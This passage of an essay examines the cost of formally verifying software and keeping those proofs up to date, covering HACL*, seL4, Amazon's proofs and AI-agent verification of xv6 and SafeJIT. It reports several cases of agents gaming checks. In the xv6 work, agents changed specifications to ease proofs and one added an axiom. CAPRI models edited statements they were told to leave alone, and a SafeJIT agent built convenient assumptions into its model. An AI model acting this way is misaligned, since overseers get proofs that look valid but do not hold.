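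The verified code is mostly faster than C but much slower than assembly. The −63% for the vector version of ChaCha20 is not a like-for-like result, because that version works on several pieces of data at once and OpenSSL's C version doesn't.

These timings also rely on GCC, an unverified compiler. When the team compiled the library with CompCert, a Curve25519 key exchange took 981,000 cycles instead of 155,000, mainly because CompCert had no built-in support for 128-bit integers. Users therefore had to choose between a proof that reached down to the machine code and competitive speed. The team recommended GCC where speed mattered, and most users would presumably choose it too.

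Mozilla added the verified Curve25519 code to Firefox in 2017. Mozilla (2017) reported that it was "almost 20% faster" than the old code, although the speeds in the same announcement, 19,500 operations a second against 15,100, work out to 29%. Much of that gain came from replacing old code, since HACL\* was only about 5% faster than libsodium, a good unverified library. Still, Mozilla got verified code without losing speed, and because researchers supplied the proof, it only had to fit the code into its browser.

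HACL\* became the most widely used product of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with partners at Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. The retrospective Project Everest (2025) lists the Linux kernel, Python and the WireGuard VPN among the users of the project's cryptography. By then HACL\* had about 245,000 lines of source, which produced 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Its assembly implementations of AES-GCM encryption and a new Curve25519 were the fastest available, verified or not, when the team released them.

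The project also produced a tool that turns a description of a data format into a verified program for reading it. Since 2021, programs generated by this tool have checked the headers of every network message entering or leaving the virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A format description doesn't cover the rest of the cloud software, but attackers often get in through mistakes in how software reads messages.

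Everest set out to verify everything needed for secure web connections, but it never attempted HTTPS itself and did not finish the proof of the TLS handshake, in which a browser and a server agree on keys. The team wrote a detailed proof on paper and a complete working program, but never joined the two in a form a computer could check, partly because the large team's priorities shifted. Some members came from IronFleet, an earlier project that proved the correctness of programs through which several computers reach agreement. When Everest began, its members thought few such research systems were mature or modular enough to sell. They concluded from their own experience that companies readily adopt a verified component that fits into existing software, but that a large replacement takes too much work to integrate.

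### Faster code at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, goes further and presents verification as a way to make software faster. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports that over ten years the company's verified code has often outperformed the unverified code it replaced. One reason it gives is that fixing the bugs a proof uncovers often also speeds up the program. The other is that engineers with a proof feel free to try more aggressive optimisations.

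The clearest figures are for s2n-bignum, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. Amazon's engineers write it by hand in assembly and verify it. AWS (2024) compared its cryptographic library before and after adopting this code on Graviton2, a server processor Amazon designed.

| Operations per second | Before | With verified assembly | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA signature, 2048-bit key | 299 | 496 | 66% |
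| RSA signature, 3072-bit key | 95 | 126 | 33% |
| RSA signature, 4096-bit key | 42 | 78 | 86% |
| Curve25519 multiplication | 6,497 | 12,868 | 98% |

These gains come from tuning the code for one processor, with the help of published optimisations that anyone could use, rather than from the proof. The proof determines whether a careful company would dare to release the code. Amazon's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes disk-encryption code that handles five blocks of data at a time, with special treatment for incomplete blocks at the end. The engineers thought it too complex for human reviewers to guarantee that it was correct, and a mistake could have exposed customers' data. A less careful competitor could take that risk and release the same assembly without a proof, which would run just as fast and cost less to write.

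Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster* also credits verification with shortening the development of Amazon's new RSA code, presumably because reviewers had less to check. Amazon is reporting on its own engineering, and without a similar unverified project for comparison, it is hard to know how much time the proofs saved.

The economics depend heavily on Amazon's size. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on servers, and those servers spend 2% of their time on RSA signatures. Making signatures 66% faster cuts that time by about 40% and saves roughly $8 million a year, enough to pay for more than 50 person-years of work at the seL4 rate. A company with a $1 million server bill would save $8,000, too little to pay for verification, but it can still use the code because Amazon publishes the library. Amazon also automatically reruns its proofs about s2n, its program for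 secure connections, whenever the code changes.

### Cheap proofs, slow programs

Language models have made some of these proofs much cheaper. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, July 2026) describes a new attempt by Langley, who had given up on proving addition 12 years earlier. Langley wrote a program in Lean that decompresses Zstandard files, and several language models proved properties of it in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

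A fast decompressor depends on these properties. Zstandard decodes data by moving between entries in a table. Each entry gives a symbol to output, a starting position, and the number of bits to read. The value of those bits is added to the starting position to find the next entry. In a table with entries 0 to 15, an entry with starting position 12 that reads two bits can lead to 12, 13, 14 or 15, which all exist. If a faulty table made the program read three bits there, it could jump to entry 19 and read whatever was in memory. Checking for this at every step takes time, so fast decompressors assume it can't happen. The models proved that no table the program builds can cause such a jump, so the check is unnecessary.

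Langley's decompressor was still ten times slower than the standard one. Lean is a high-level language, and removing a few checks doesn't make up for that. The obvious remedy is to write the critical parts in assembly and prove that they match the Lean version, as Amazon's engineers do with other tools. Langley and several models managed this only for tiny functions. Even a small example supplied with the proof tool needed more memory than Langley's computer had. These were a few experiments by one person during a year of rapid change, so they are better evidence of where the difficulty was than of how long it will last.

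Langley's project was inspired by lean-zip, the verified version of zlib that de Moura described. Lean-zip's proofs cover compression and decompression, but not the code that opens archive files. As with CompCert, a search for bugs found faults only in the parts that nobody had proved. The code that opens archives tried to reserve as much memory as the file specified, without checking the number. The search also found a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program, which the proofs assume to be correct.

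### Were these the easy cases?

A sceptic can reply that researchers picked targets that suited their method. Project Everest itself calls cryptography an ideal candidate for verification. The rules of C are more complicated, but Leroy needed only 1,100 lines to define CompCert's source language. Cryptographic functions and C also change slowly. A published standard fixes what Curve25519 must compute, so a proof finished in 2017 still applies. Because every browser needs the same function, one proof can serve a billion people. Very little commercial software has all these advantages, and a company's own product often has none.

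Verified programs do tend to be ones whose specifications are easy to write, but such programs can still be hard to get right. Every compiler in the 2011 tests had bugs, and Langley's mistake was in a function that takes a few lines to define. These components also matter out of proportion to their size, since an error in a compiler or an encryption routine can undermine everything built on it. Companies adopted the verified versions because ordinary methods had not made these components reliable enough, or had done so only by giving up speed.

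Project Everest also allows a comparison that is less affected by the choice of target, because its plan included both the encryption routines and the TLS handshake, and the same group worked on both in the same language. The routines are now in Firefox and Linux, whereas the proof of the handshake was still incomplete after nine years. The handshake has a published standard and as many potential users as the routines, but it is an exchange of messages between two machines that an attacker may interrupt at any point, and its security depends on how all the steps fit together. Software in which an AI acts for a user is more like the handshake than like a hash function, and it usually has no published standard.

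An AI developer can therefore have verified encryption and a verified compiler for little more than the cost of installing them, and its software sometimes runs faster as a result. Its competitors can install them too, so it doesn't gain much of an advantage. Verifying the developer's own code would cost it more, because no one else will pay for the work and the code may change every week.

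## Keeping proofs valid when code changes

When a developer changes a verified program, its proof may need repair. *Proof Repair* (Ringer, 2021) quotes a 1977 critique according to which there was no reason to think a modified program would be any easier to verify than the original. Records published since then suggest that it is usually much easier, but that a small change occasionally requires a large fraction of the effort that went into the first proof. How often that happens largely determines how much a verified product costs to maintain.

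### How one new feature breaks a proof

CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that finds memory another program no longer needs and frees it for reuse. It sorts objects into generations by age. To clean the youngest generation, it follows pointers from the program's variables and from objects it has already moved, moves every young object it reaches into an older generation, and reuses the space. It saves time by not searching the older generations. This is safe only if no older object points to a younger one, because the collector would miss that pointer.

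In the original version, no older object could point to a younger one, because a program could not change an object's pointers after creating it. The proof therefore used this condition as an invariant.

Then the developers allowed programs to update objects. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, gives the example of an object *x* in generation 2 that now points to an object *y* in generation 0. If nothing else points to *y*, the old collector would miss it and reuse its memory while *x* still needed it. The remedy is to record the location of every such pointer when the program creates it, and to have the collector follow the recorded pointers first. In the routine that cleans a generation, this adds a single function call. In the proof, the damage spreads:

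1. The old invariant is now false, so nobody can apply the lemmas that assume it.
2. Someone has to find a replacement. Here it is "every pointer from an older object to a younger one is on record".
3. Every operation must preserve the new invariant. After cleaning a generation, for example, the collector erases that generation's records, and the proof must show that no remaining pointer needed them.
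4. Lemmas that relied on the old invariant need new proofs, and often new statements. Each new statement can break the lemmas that use it.
5. The proof assistant has to recheck every file that depends on any of these.

The repair required changes from the proofs about the C code through to the final theorem, which states that a garbage collection preserves everything the program can still reach. A shortcut would have been to keep the old condition as an assumption of the theorem. The proof assistant would have accepted this, but the theorem would then have covered only programs that never used the new feature. Wang found a leftover assumption of this kind after the main theorem had passed the checker.

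### What changes cost the seL4 team

The seL4 team has kept its proof up to date since completing it in 2009. Klein and colleagues describe how much work several changes took, including some the team made while working on the first proof.

| Change to seL4 | Code affected | Time to write | Time to re-verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | very little | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing ones | little | 1 day | under a quarter of a person-month |
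| Reply capabilities | under 5% | not stated | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% changed, 37% added | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

The size of a code change does not reliably predict how long it takes to re-verify. Reply capabilities affected about a tenth as much code as the interrupt and memory features, but took at least half as long to re-verify. A capability is a token that gives a program permission to do something, and a reply capability is a single-use permission to answer one message. The existing proof relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. With reply capabilities, the kernel did both during ordinary message passing, so the team had to prove that those conditions held on many new paths through the code. Some of the conditions did not hold, and the team had to change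 invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

Verification also saved some maintenance. In one case, knowing the invariants let a programmer shorten an optimisation from about 20 lines to one. The team no longer had to change the verified code to fix coding errors, a common reason for changing ordinary software.

Klein and colleagues said they could not give a general figure for how much work a change would take. Gerwin Klein called predicting it "a bit of a black art" on the project's mailing list (Gerwin, 2015). Many cases were easy to predict, but a change to something central could invalidate much of the proof. The team tried to pick changes that suited the kernel's existing design, so its record probably understates the work a less selective developer would face. It put experimental features on a separate, unverified branch, where some stayed for a while. Outsiders who wanted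 a new verified feature or a port to another processor had to fund it, and Klein did not give a price.

The original proof of the seL4 microkernel took four years, and by 2016 the team had been maintaining it for seven. In slides from that year, Klein and colleagues quote a team member who said that learning Isabelle was easy and learning microkernels was not too bad, but finding your way around 500,000 lines of proof was hard. A company that lost its proof engineers would therefore have trouble replacing them.

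### Designing proofs that survive changes

*Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* describes how Woos, Wilcox and colleagues made a proof easier to maintain. Raft keeps copies of the same data consistent on several computers, even when some of them crash or the network loses messages. The team verified its version in Verdi, a Rocq framework for such systems. The program has 530 lines and the proof 50,000, about 94 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 19 for seL4. The proof needed 90 invariants, many of which depended on each other. At first the team spent most of its time reworking proofs after small changes, and in one early proof a change of plan meant updating nearly every line.

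Over about 18 months, the team developed rules to limit how far the effects of a change could spread. One rule let proofs about the rest of the system use a few stated facts about a function, but never its code. For example, some proofs need to know only that the function that handles timeouts doesn't change the stored list of commands. As long as that stays true, a programmer can rewrite the function without breaking those proofs. The team also kept the statement of each theorem in a separate file from its proof. Editing a proof then didn't force Rocq to recheck everything that used the theorem, which made rechecking more than 100 times faster.

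The team later swapped two steps in the program so that it would answer users sooner. About 85 of the invariants described the system's internal state, and their proofs all relied on one lemma that hid the order of the steps. Repairing that lemma took about three hours and fixed all 85. The other five invariants described what users see and had no such lemma, so repairing their proofs took another three hours, or about 36 minutes each, compared with about two minutes each for the 85. Woos and colleagues admit that this was close to a best case, and that they were keen to make the change partly because they knew the proofs would be easy to update.

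Amazon avoided most repairs to its s2n proofs by leaving the details to an automatic solver. Engineers write a specification of each function, and the solver checks whether the C code computes the same thing. The proofs have no handwritten steps that could break when a programmer rewrites the inside of a function. From November 2016, the proofs ran alongside the ordinary tests whenever someone changed the code or proposed a change. They ran 956 times in roughly the first year, and engineers had to update them by hand only three times, finishing each update before the code review ended. The original proofs took about 14 months of work. Even if every update took a full week, at that rate the updates would take about 20 years to add up to the same amount of work.

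But many of those 956 runs followed changes to code that the proofs didn't cover. The s2n proofs also establish less than the seL4 proof. The solver can handle only one message length at a time, so for some functions the engineers checked a selection of lengths rather than every length up to 16 kilobytes. For the TLS handshake, they proved that s2n exchanges its messages in an order the standard allows, and assumed that the standard was secure. Amazon accepted a more limited guarantee than Project Everest sought, and a developer who can do the same gets a proof that is much cheaper to maintain.

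### Tools that patch broken proofs

Ringer, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues (2020), in *REPLICA*, recorded the work of a group of intermediate and expert Rocq users (eight, according to Ringer's thesis) for a month to see how they repaired proofs. In 75% of the fixes to broken proofs, they left the proof alone and changed something earlier in the file, such as a specification. Many changes were repetitive. One expert altered how a lemma wrote two of its arguments, then made similar edits to ten other definitions and lemmas. Five lemmas broke, and the expert gave up on the proofs of four.

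Repetitive repairs are good candidates for automation. In one release of Rocq, a developer redefined the function that converts integers to real numbers, which broke 18 proofs in the standard library and many more in other people's projects. The developer wrote a lemma relating the old conversion to the new one and used it to fix most of the broken library proofs. Other users had to work out the same fix themselves. PUMPKIN PATCH, a tool designed to spare users this work, compares a proof before and after someone has repaired it, extracts the part of the repair that applies more generally, and turns it into a patch for other proofs that broke for the same reason.

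Ringer tested the prototype only on a few past changes. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* describes a later version that handles a change from one data type to an equivalent one, such as from unary to binary numbers. It can repair developments of about 10,000 lines in seconds. These tools need a close relation between the old version and the new one, or an example of a finished repair. They couldn't have repaired CertiGC, because the old proof didn't contain the invariant that the repair needed.

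### Repair by language models

Language models can attempt repairs that nobody has written a rule for. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of using them to repair twelve broken Isabelle proofs from four projects. Each method had three attempts at each proof. The models produced valid repairs in 138 of 180 runs (77%), and the best method succeeded in 32 of 36. Twelve proofs is a small sample, though, and repeated attempts at the same proofs add little to it.

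Isabelle accepted 144 of the candidate repairs, but six of them had changed text that the developer had told the model to leave alone. Isabelle cannot detect such changes because it checks only the version it receives. All six came from methods that let the model edit the whole file. Restricting the model to the body of the proof eliminated the violations and reduced the number of successful repairs only slightly, from 31 to 29 out of 36. This safeguard works only where the statements should stay the same. A change like the one to CertiGC also requires new statements.

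Wang made that repair with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex proposed the new invariant, wrote its first formal definition and helped repair the proofs. Wang decided whether the invariant was the right one, reviewed the theorem statements and limited changes to the specification. Codex's ability to find the invariant is encouraging because the seL4 team spent most of its effort on invariants. But people had already done much of the groundwork, and Wang had no baseline for measuring a speedup.

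Other systems need less supervision. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (July 2026) describes ACDC, which tests a verified compiler, has an agent fix the faults, and then updates the correctness proofs automatically. It can do this even when a fix changes the formal definition of what programs mean. That definition is part of the specification, so someone still needs to check that the new theorem is the intended one. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes AutoReal-Prover, which writes proofs for seL4 and could help maintain it, but someone must first supply the theorem.

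Proofs written by models may also need less repair than expected. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested Lean proofs on rewritten versions of the programs they described. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, those written by models stayed valid after 43% of the rewrites, compared with 11% for the reference proofs. Adding just the name of one helper function to the proof fixed 109 of the 139 failures on which the researchers tried it.

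### When repairs overtake the first proof

The total cost of repairs passes that of the first proof after

years = first proof / (average repair × changes per year)

The seL4 proof took 11 person-years, or 2,420 working days at 220 days a year. Suppose the developers make one change to the verified code every week. Most changes are local and take 2.5 days to re-verify, but some are fundamental, as with reply capabilities, and take a person-year. If *p* is the share of fundamental changes, the average repair takes 2.5(1 − *p*) + 220*p* days.

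| Share of fundamental changes | Average repair, days | Changes until repairs match the first proof | Years at one change a week | Full-time proof engineers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 968 | 18.6 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 4.7 | 518 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 13.4 | 181 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 24.3 | 100 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 46.0 | 53 | 1.0 | 10.9 |

The answer ranges from one year to almost 19, depending on a share that none of these projects has published. Gerwin Klein's remark that central changes were uncommon suggests a low share for seL4, but the team chose its changes partly to keep that share low. The effort per repair is also uncertain. The seL4 figures cover a handful of changes by one expert team, the Raft figures cover a single change, and Amazon didn't publish how many hours its three updates took. *REPLICA* followed too few people to show how often a typical change breaks a proof,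 and *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of people writing proofs in F\* and Verus, also had only eight participants. Calculating a usable rate would require a record of every change to a verified product over several years, with the hours spent on each repair.

The table suggests that automating fundamental repairs would save the most work. If 5% of changes are fundamental, they account for 82% of the repair work, so a solver that handled every local change with no human work would save only 18%. If language models cut the work of fundamental repairs to a tenth, the average repair would fall from 13.4 days to 3.5. AI would probably reduce the work of the first proof too. If it reduced both by the same proportion, total repair work would overtake the work of the first proof on the same date as before, but the combined total would be much smaller.

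### A product rewritten every week

At seL4's 2014 labour rate, the 3.2 engineers in the 5% case would cost about $440,000 a year. A large AI company could easily afford that for a component the size of seL4, but the delay might be too long. Four people sharing a repair that takes one person-year would need about three months, even if they divided the work perfectly. In that time, the product would go through 13 more weekly versions, any of which could break the proof they are repairing. The company could hold back its releases, ship versions without a valid proof, or restrict verification to parts that seldom change.

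The last option has worked well for Amazon. The standard for one of the algorithms verified in s2n changed only once between 2002 and 2018, and the revision didn't affect what the algorithm computes. An AI company could similarly verify the program that limits what its AI may do, and leave the rest of the product free to change. This wouldn't help with proofs about the neural network itself, since retraining can change all of its weights at once.

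If the weekly changes add features, the specification has to change too, and current AI agents are less reliable at that. *SWE-Proof* (2026) turned 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, along with others from a second benchmark, into verification tasks. Given a correct specification, agents resolved many more of the issues than they did unaided. Verification also caught defects that the projects' hidden tests missed, about a quarter of the total. When agents had to write the specification themselves, they did no better than unaided, because their specifications left out part of the behaviour the issue called for. A company that adds features every week would therefore need people to write or carefully review new specifications every week, even if models repaired all the proofs.

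## The xv6 kernel, verified with AI agents in 102 days

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. It runs several programs at once on several processor cores, and its file system is meant to survive power failures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report verifying its kernel, about 6,600 lines of C and assembly code, with AI agents writing the proofs. They had a theorem about the kernel after 77 days, and by day 102 they had extended the work to some of the programs that run on top of it. Transcripts of most of the agents' sessions survive, so it is possible to estimate what the proof cost.

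### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about the kernel's binary, the exact bytes that the processor runs. If a computer with a RISC-V processor starts with those bytes in memory and the standard xv6 disk, the kernel's invariants hold from then on, whatever programs users run and whenever the power fails. So no program can corrupt the kernel, and the file system is consistent after every crash. Another theorem covers the console. If a user types commands built from `echo`, `cat`, `grep` and a few others, the console shows only what those commands are allowed to print.

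The proof is about the binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Users of the HACL\* cryptography library had to choose between a verified compiler and a fast one, but the xv6 proof covers the output of GCC, including its optimisations. For example, where the C code divides by 360, GCC replaces the slow division with a shift and a multiplication by a 64-bit constant, which works only for exact multiples of 360. The proof establishes that this gives the right answer here.

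The theorem does not guarantee that the kernel makes progress. The logic behind it counts a processor that repeats one harmless instruction forever as running safely, so a kernel that froze could still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also does not rule out one program's secrets leaking to another. The kernel still halts by design when it runs out of certain resources, such as entries in its table of files in use.

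To know exactly what the console theorem guarantees, someone would have to read about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus 21,000 lines of the official RISC-V model. Some of the definitions were wrong at first. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 small tests to compare their model with an emulator, a simulated processor and a real one, and found 35 discrepancies. In one of the more serious discrepancies, the model's disk always handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. The proof was valid for the original model but didn't apply to a disk like the emulator's. Kaashoek and Zeldovich corrected the model and then had to update the proof of the disk driver.

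### What the researchers did and what the agents did

The proofs use separation logic, in which every piece of memory has an owner and code may read or write only what it owns. Code that acquires a lock gains ownership of the data it protects, and gives up ownership when it releases the lock. Each function can therefore be verified separately, even though other cores are running other functions. This method also exposes missing locks. When xv6 cleaned up after a finished program, it changed the record of the program's parent while holding the wrong lock. The proof of that function could not be completed because the code didn't own the record.

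The researchers decided which abstractions to use and which invariants should protect the shared data. The agents, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote the proofs and most of the intermediate specifications, and Rocq checked the results. Each function's specification and proof were in separate files, to make clear what agents were allowed to change. Before the researchers introduced this rule, agents sometimes changed a specification to make its proof easier.

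The researchers didn't have to check every intermediate specification, because a bad one usually causes problems elsewhere. For instance, agents separately verified two kernel routines that sent text to the console. The two proofs couldn't be combined, because each depended on its routine having sole control of the device. This conflict revealed a real bug, since the routines could overflow the device's buffer if both ran at once.

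Agents were poor at inventing abstractions. Left alone, they described the file system in terms of individual bytes on the disk, which made the specifications long and fragile. They could finish the file system proofs only after the researchers made them describe files and directories instead. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers threw out the work and restarted with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each.

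Two failures are more worrying, because a proof checker can't catch them by itself. In one, an agent ran into a bug in xv6, failed to recognise it, and got around it by altering the kernel's code and adding a new axiom. Rocq accepts axioms, so someone has to check which ones a theorem depends on. In the other, the theorem about crashes was worthless for a while because it assumed that every reboot started from a fresh copy of the original disk, not from the disk as the crash had left it. An agent had recorded this assumption in its design notes, which ran to 165,000 lines by the end, but the researchers hadn't read that far.

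The project found 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in `grep`, one in the RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean. One kernel bug had gone unnoticed because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which starts with a certain memory feature switched on. Under the RISC-V specification, that feature should start switched off, and xv6 never switched it on. On hardware that followed the specification, the kernel would not have handled the resulting errors.

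### What it cost

The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words, and the agents ran for a combined 2,153 hours. The project produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq, about 330,000 of which came from automatic translation tools. Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus an unstated amount on cloud computers.

The subscription price is a poor guide to what the work would cost a company paying per token. The agents wrote 235.3 million tokens but read 174.3 billion, about 740 times as many, because a model rereads its whole working history at every step. Providers cache recently processed text and charge less for reading it again. The cache supplied 171.8 billion of the tokens read, all but 2.5 billion.

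The project used several Claude models, and the published totals don't separate them, so the table prices all the tokens at four sets of rates. The rates for Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the others from Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Rates | Price per million tokens (cached, other input, output) | Cached input | Other input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20, $4, $20 | $34,400 | $10,000 | $4,700 | $49,100 |
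| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20, $8, $40 | $34,400 | $20,000 | $9,400 | $63,800 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.50, $5, $25 | $85,900 | $12,500 | $5,900 | $104,300 |
| A dearer tier on the same list | $1, $10, $50 | $171,800 | $25,000 | $11,800 | $208,600 |

The Opus 5 rates seem a reasonable middle estimate for work done in the summer of 2026, before the newest models made cached text cheaper. At those rates, rereading cached text accounts for 82% of the bill and writing for 6%.

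Even $104,300 is too low, because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default and about 9% of the sessions are missing. If the missing sessions were typical, including them would bring the bill to about $115,000. A surcharge for putting text into the cache could add as much as another $12,500.

The researchers' time is also a large cost. They don't report their hours, but two people working full time for 102 days would be 0.56 person-years, or $78,000 at seL4's 2014 labour rate. This estimate could be too high, because they may well have worked less than full time, or too low, because senior researchers cost more than that rate. Adding it to the $115,000 for tokens gives about $193,000, which is more than 60 times the cost of the subscriptions and comes to $29 per line of kernel code. The cost per line would be $20 at the lowest token prices in the table, and about $55 at the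 highest token prices and seL4's higher 2010 labour rate.

### Compared with seL4

The comparable work on seL4, which covers its specifications, tools and proofs but not its code, took 20.5 person-years, or about $327 per line. By this estimate, the xv6 proof cost about an eleventh as much per line. Excluding seL4's tools and specifications lowers its figure to $175 per line, and the xv6 proof then cost about a sixth as much. But the two projects differ in almost every respect that affects cost.

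| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The C code does only what a full specification of the kernel allows | The kernel keeps its invariants, and the console output is right for certain commands |
| Level | C source, with the compiler, assembly and start-up code on trust | Binary, including assembly and start-up code |
| Concurrency | One core, with interrupts handled at a few chosen points | Several cores, with interrupts possible during most kernel code |
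| Disk | Drivers and file system outside the kernel | Disk driver and file system inside the kernel and the proof |
| Design | Planned with verification in mind | An existing kernel, nearly unchanged apart from bug fixes |
| People | A team that developed its methods along the way | Two researchers who had worked on verified file systems since 2015, one of them a co-author of xv6 |
| Tools | Nine person-years of new tools and libraries | A new framework on top of an existing logic, Iris, and an existing processor model |

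Some of these differences make xv6 look cheaper than it should. Its main theorem guarantees less about what each request to the kernel does, although many of the intermediate specifications include that detail. The $29 also excludes the years of labour that other people had spent on Iris and the processor model. The researchers' experience probably matters most, since the agents got stuck on decisions that the researchers knew how to make. A company without such people might get much less out of the same agents.

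On the other hand, the xv6 proof deals with several cores, real interrupts and a disk that writes directly to memory, all of which the seL4 team left out. The cost per line also includes proofs about the shell and other user programs, whose code isn't counted in the 6,600 lines. Agents seem to cut the cost of a first proof several times over for experts, but the factor of eleven isn't a reliable estimate.

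The proof is far longer than a human team would have written. Agents wrote about 190 lines of Rocq for each line of the kernel, ten times seL4's ratio, partly because they spelled out steps that a person would have left to automation. Spelling out these steps made the proofs quicker to check. Later, the researchers asked an agent to translate everything into Lean. The agent needed some supervision, but the Lean version was half as long and took about a fifth of the time to check.

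Calculating the tax requires comparing the cost of the proof with the cost of the code. seL4's programmers wrote their kernel for about $35 a line at the 2014 rate. If xv6 had cost the same per line to write, the proof would have added a little over 80%, whereas seL4's full cost was 930% above the cost of its code alone.

### Repairing the proofs after every recompile

Proofs about a binary ought to be very hard to maintain, because adding a line of C near the start of the kernel moves everything after it and changes every instruction that refers to a moved address. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would put up with this.

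Agents could update the proof when the xv6 source changed. The researchers moved it to a new version of the source 26 times, and transcripts survive for 25 of those updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and times ranged from two minutes to 12.2 hours. The longest update required changing a specification as well as the addresses, because the C code had gained a new check.

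The researchers also had the agents build tools to reduce the work of later updates. Proofs came to refer to functions by name instead of numerical address wherever possible, so they stayed valid when a function moved. One script read the new binary and regenerated the files that list each function's instructions, which agents had earlier written by hand. Another replaced outdated jump distances throughout the proofs, so an agent no longer had to work out each broken step separately. Over the 26 updates, 1.54 million lines changed in generated files, compared with about 118,000 lines of specification and proof.

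The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' running time. If they used the same share of tokens, each update cost about $75 at Opus 5 rates. Re-verifying a small local optimisation in seL4 took two to three days of a person's time, which comes to $1,300 to $1,900.

Few of these updates seem comparable to seL4's reply capabilities, the small feature that took a person-year to re-verify. Changes to the hardware model better show how agents handle deeper repairs. The first version of the proof assumed that every core sees a write to memory immediately, which real processors don't guarantee. When the researchers dropped this assumption, the agent working on the disk cache got stuck for about two days. They then had two more agents criticise its design, and the three agents passed the design document back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The first agent then finished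 the proof in about two hours. A few days is far less than a person-year, but this was only one component, and the experts were there to notice that the agent was stuck.

A developer who releases software every week could manage repairs like these. Checking the whole Rocq proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, so it needn't delay a release either. The slowest part of the project was strengthening existing specifications. Each attempt took about an hour and often revealed only one further problem, and agents had more trouble revising old proofs than writing new ones. A product whose purpose keeps changing would need such revisions much more often than a kernel does.

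### SafeJIT

A second project suggests that the cost is falling, at least for weaker guarantees. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that agents wrote and verified in four weeks under one researcher's direction. (An agent also wrote the paper.) The engine includes a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. If a variable has always held a whole number, the compiler produces fast code for whole numbers and adds a check in case that changes. Leaving out a check that is needed can let an attacker pass off a number as a memory address, and browser attacks often exploit such mistakes.

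The theorem states that the engine's binary never crashes on any JavaScript program. This has to hold even for machine code that the engine generates while running. The agents therefore wrote a model of the compiler in Lean, proved that the model produces only safe code, and proved that the real compiler produces the same code as the model. The theorem doesn't require correct answers, so an engine that printed 5 for 2 + 2 would also satisfy it.

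Ebner used Claude Opus 5.5 and reports 8.4 billion input tokens, 97% of them cached, and 71 million output tokens, which would cost about $4,000 at list prices. Adding 29 days of one person's time at the 2014 rate brings the total to about $15,000, or $2.30 per line for 6,476 lines of C. At the same token prices, xv6 cost about $20 per line. SafeJIT was easier to verify because it runs on a single thread, its code could be changed whenever a proof got difficult, and it reused parts of the xv6 project.

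The proof has 485,000 lines of Lean, about 75 for every line of C, up from 45 in the first version. Ebner says the proof grew fastest where the compiler gained new optimisations, but most of the rise in the ratio seems to come from adding a second type of processor. The kernels for the two processors share most of their C code, but each has its own binary, which needs its own proof. For the original processor alone, the code grew from about 4,400 lines to 5,400 and the proof from 194,000 to 221,000, so the ratio fell slightly, from 44 to 41. The proof grew more slowly than the square law found in seL4's records would predict, although 1,000 extra lines of code are too few to test the law properly.

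The proof alone did not reveal either of the two bugs found during verification. The agent that wrote the proofs had also written the model of the operating system, and had made two convenient assumptions in it, that the processor always sees newly written code and that memory addresses are never very high. The engine relied on both. Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to try to refute the safety claim, and it pointed out both assumptions within minutes. Once the operating-system model was corrected, the proofs failed where the engine needed fixing.

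An agent wrote the first version of SafeJIT's engine from a single prompt in under two hours, but the verified version took about ten working days. A proof at xv6's price less than doubles the cost of code that people write. When an agent can write the code in an afternoon, however, even SafeJIT's much cheaper proof accounts for nearly all the time and money spent.

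## Proofs for 123 open-source libraries, and the price of a machine-written proof

The xv6 and SafeJIT proofs each covered one program that the researchers had picked or built for the purpose. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries that other people had written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The project derived its specifications from existing tests, so nobody had to rewrite the libraries or write a new specification for each one.

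### From a test to a theorem

These were fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs them for open-source software. Each library has one or more entry points, small programs that take any string of bytes and pass it to the library. A fuzz test of an image library, for example, might try to open the bytes as a picture. Most random bytes are not a valid picture, so the test checks only that the program doesn't crash, misuse memory or violate an assertion, a condition the programmer has written into the code.

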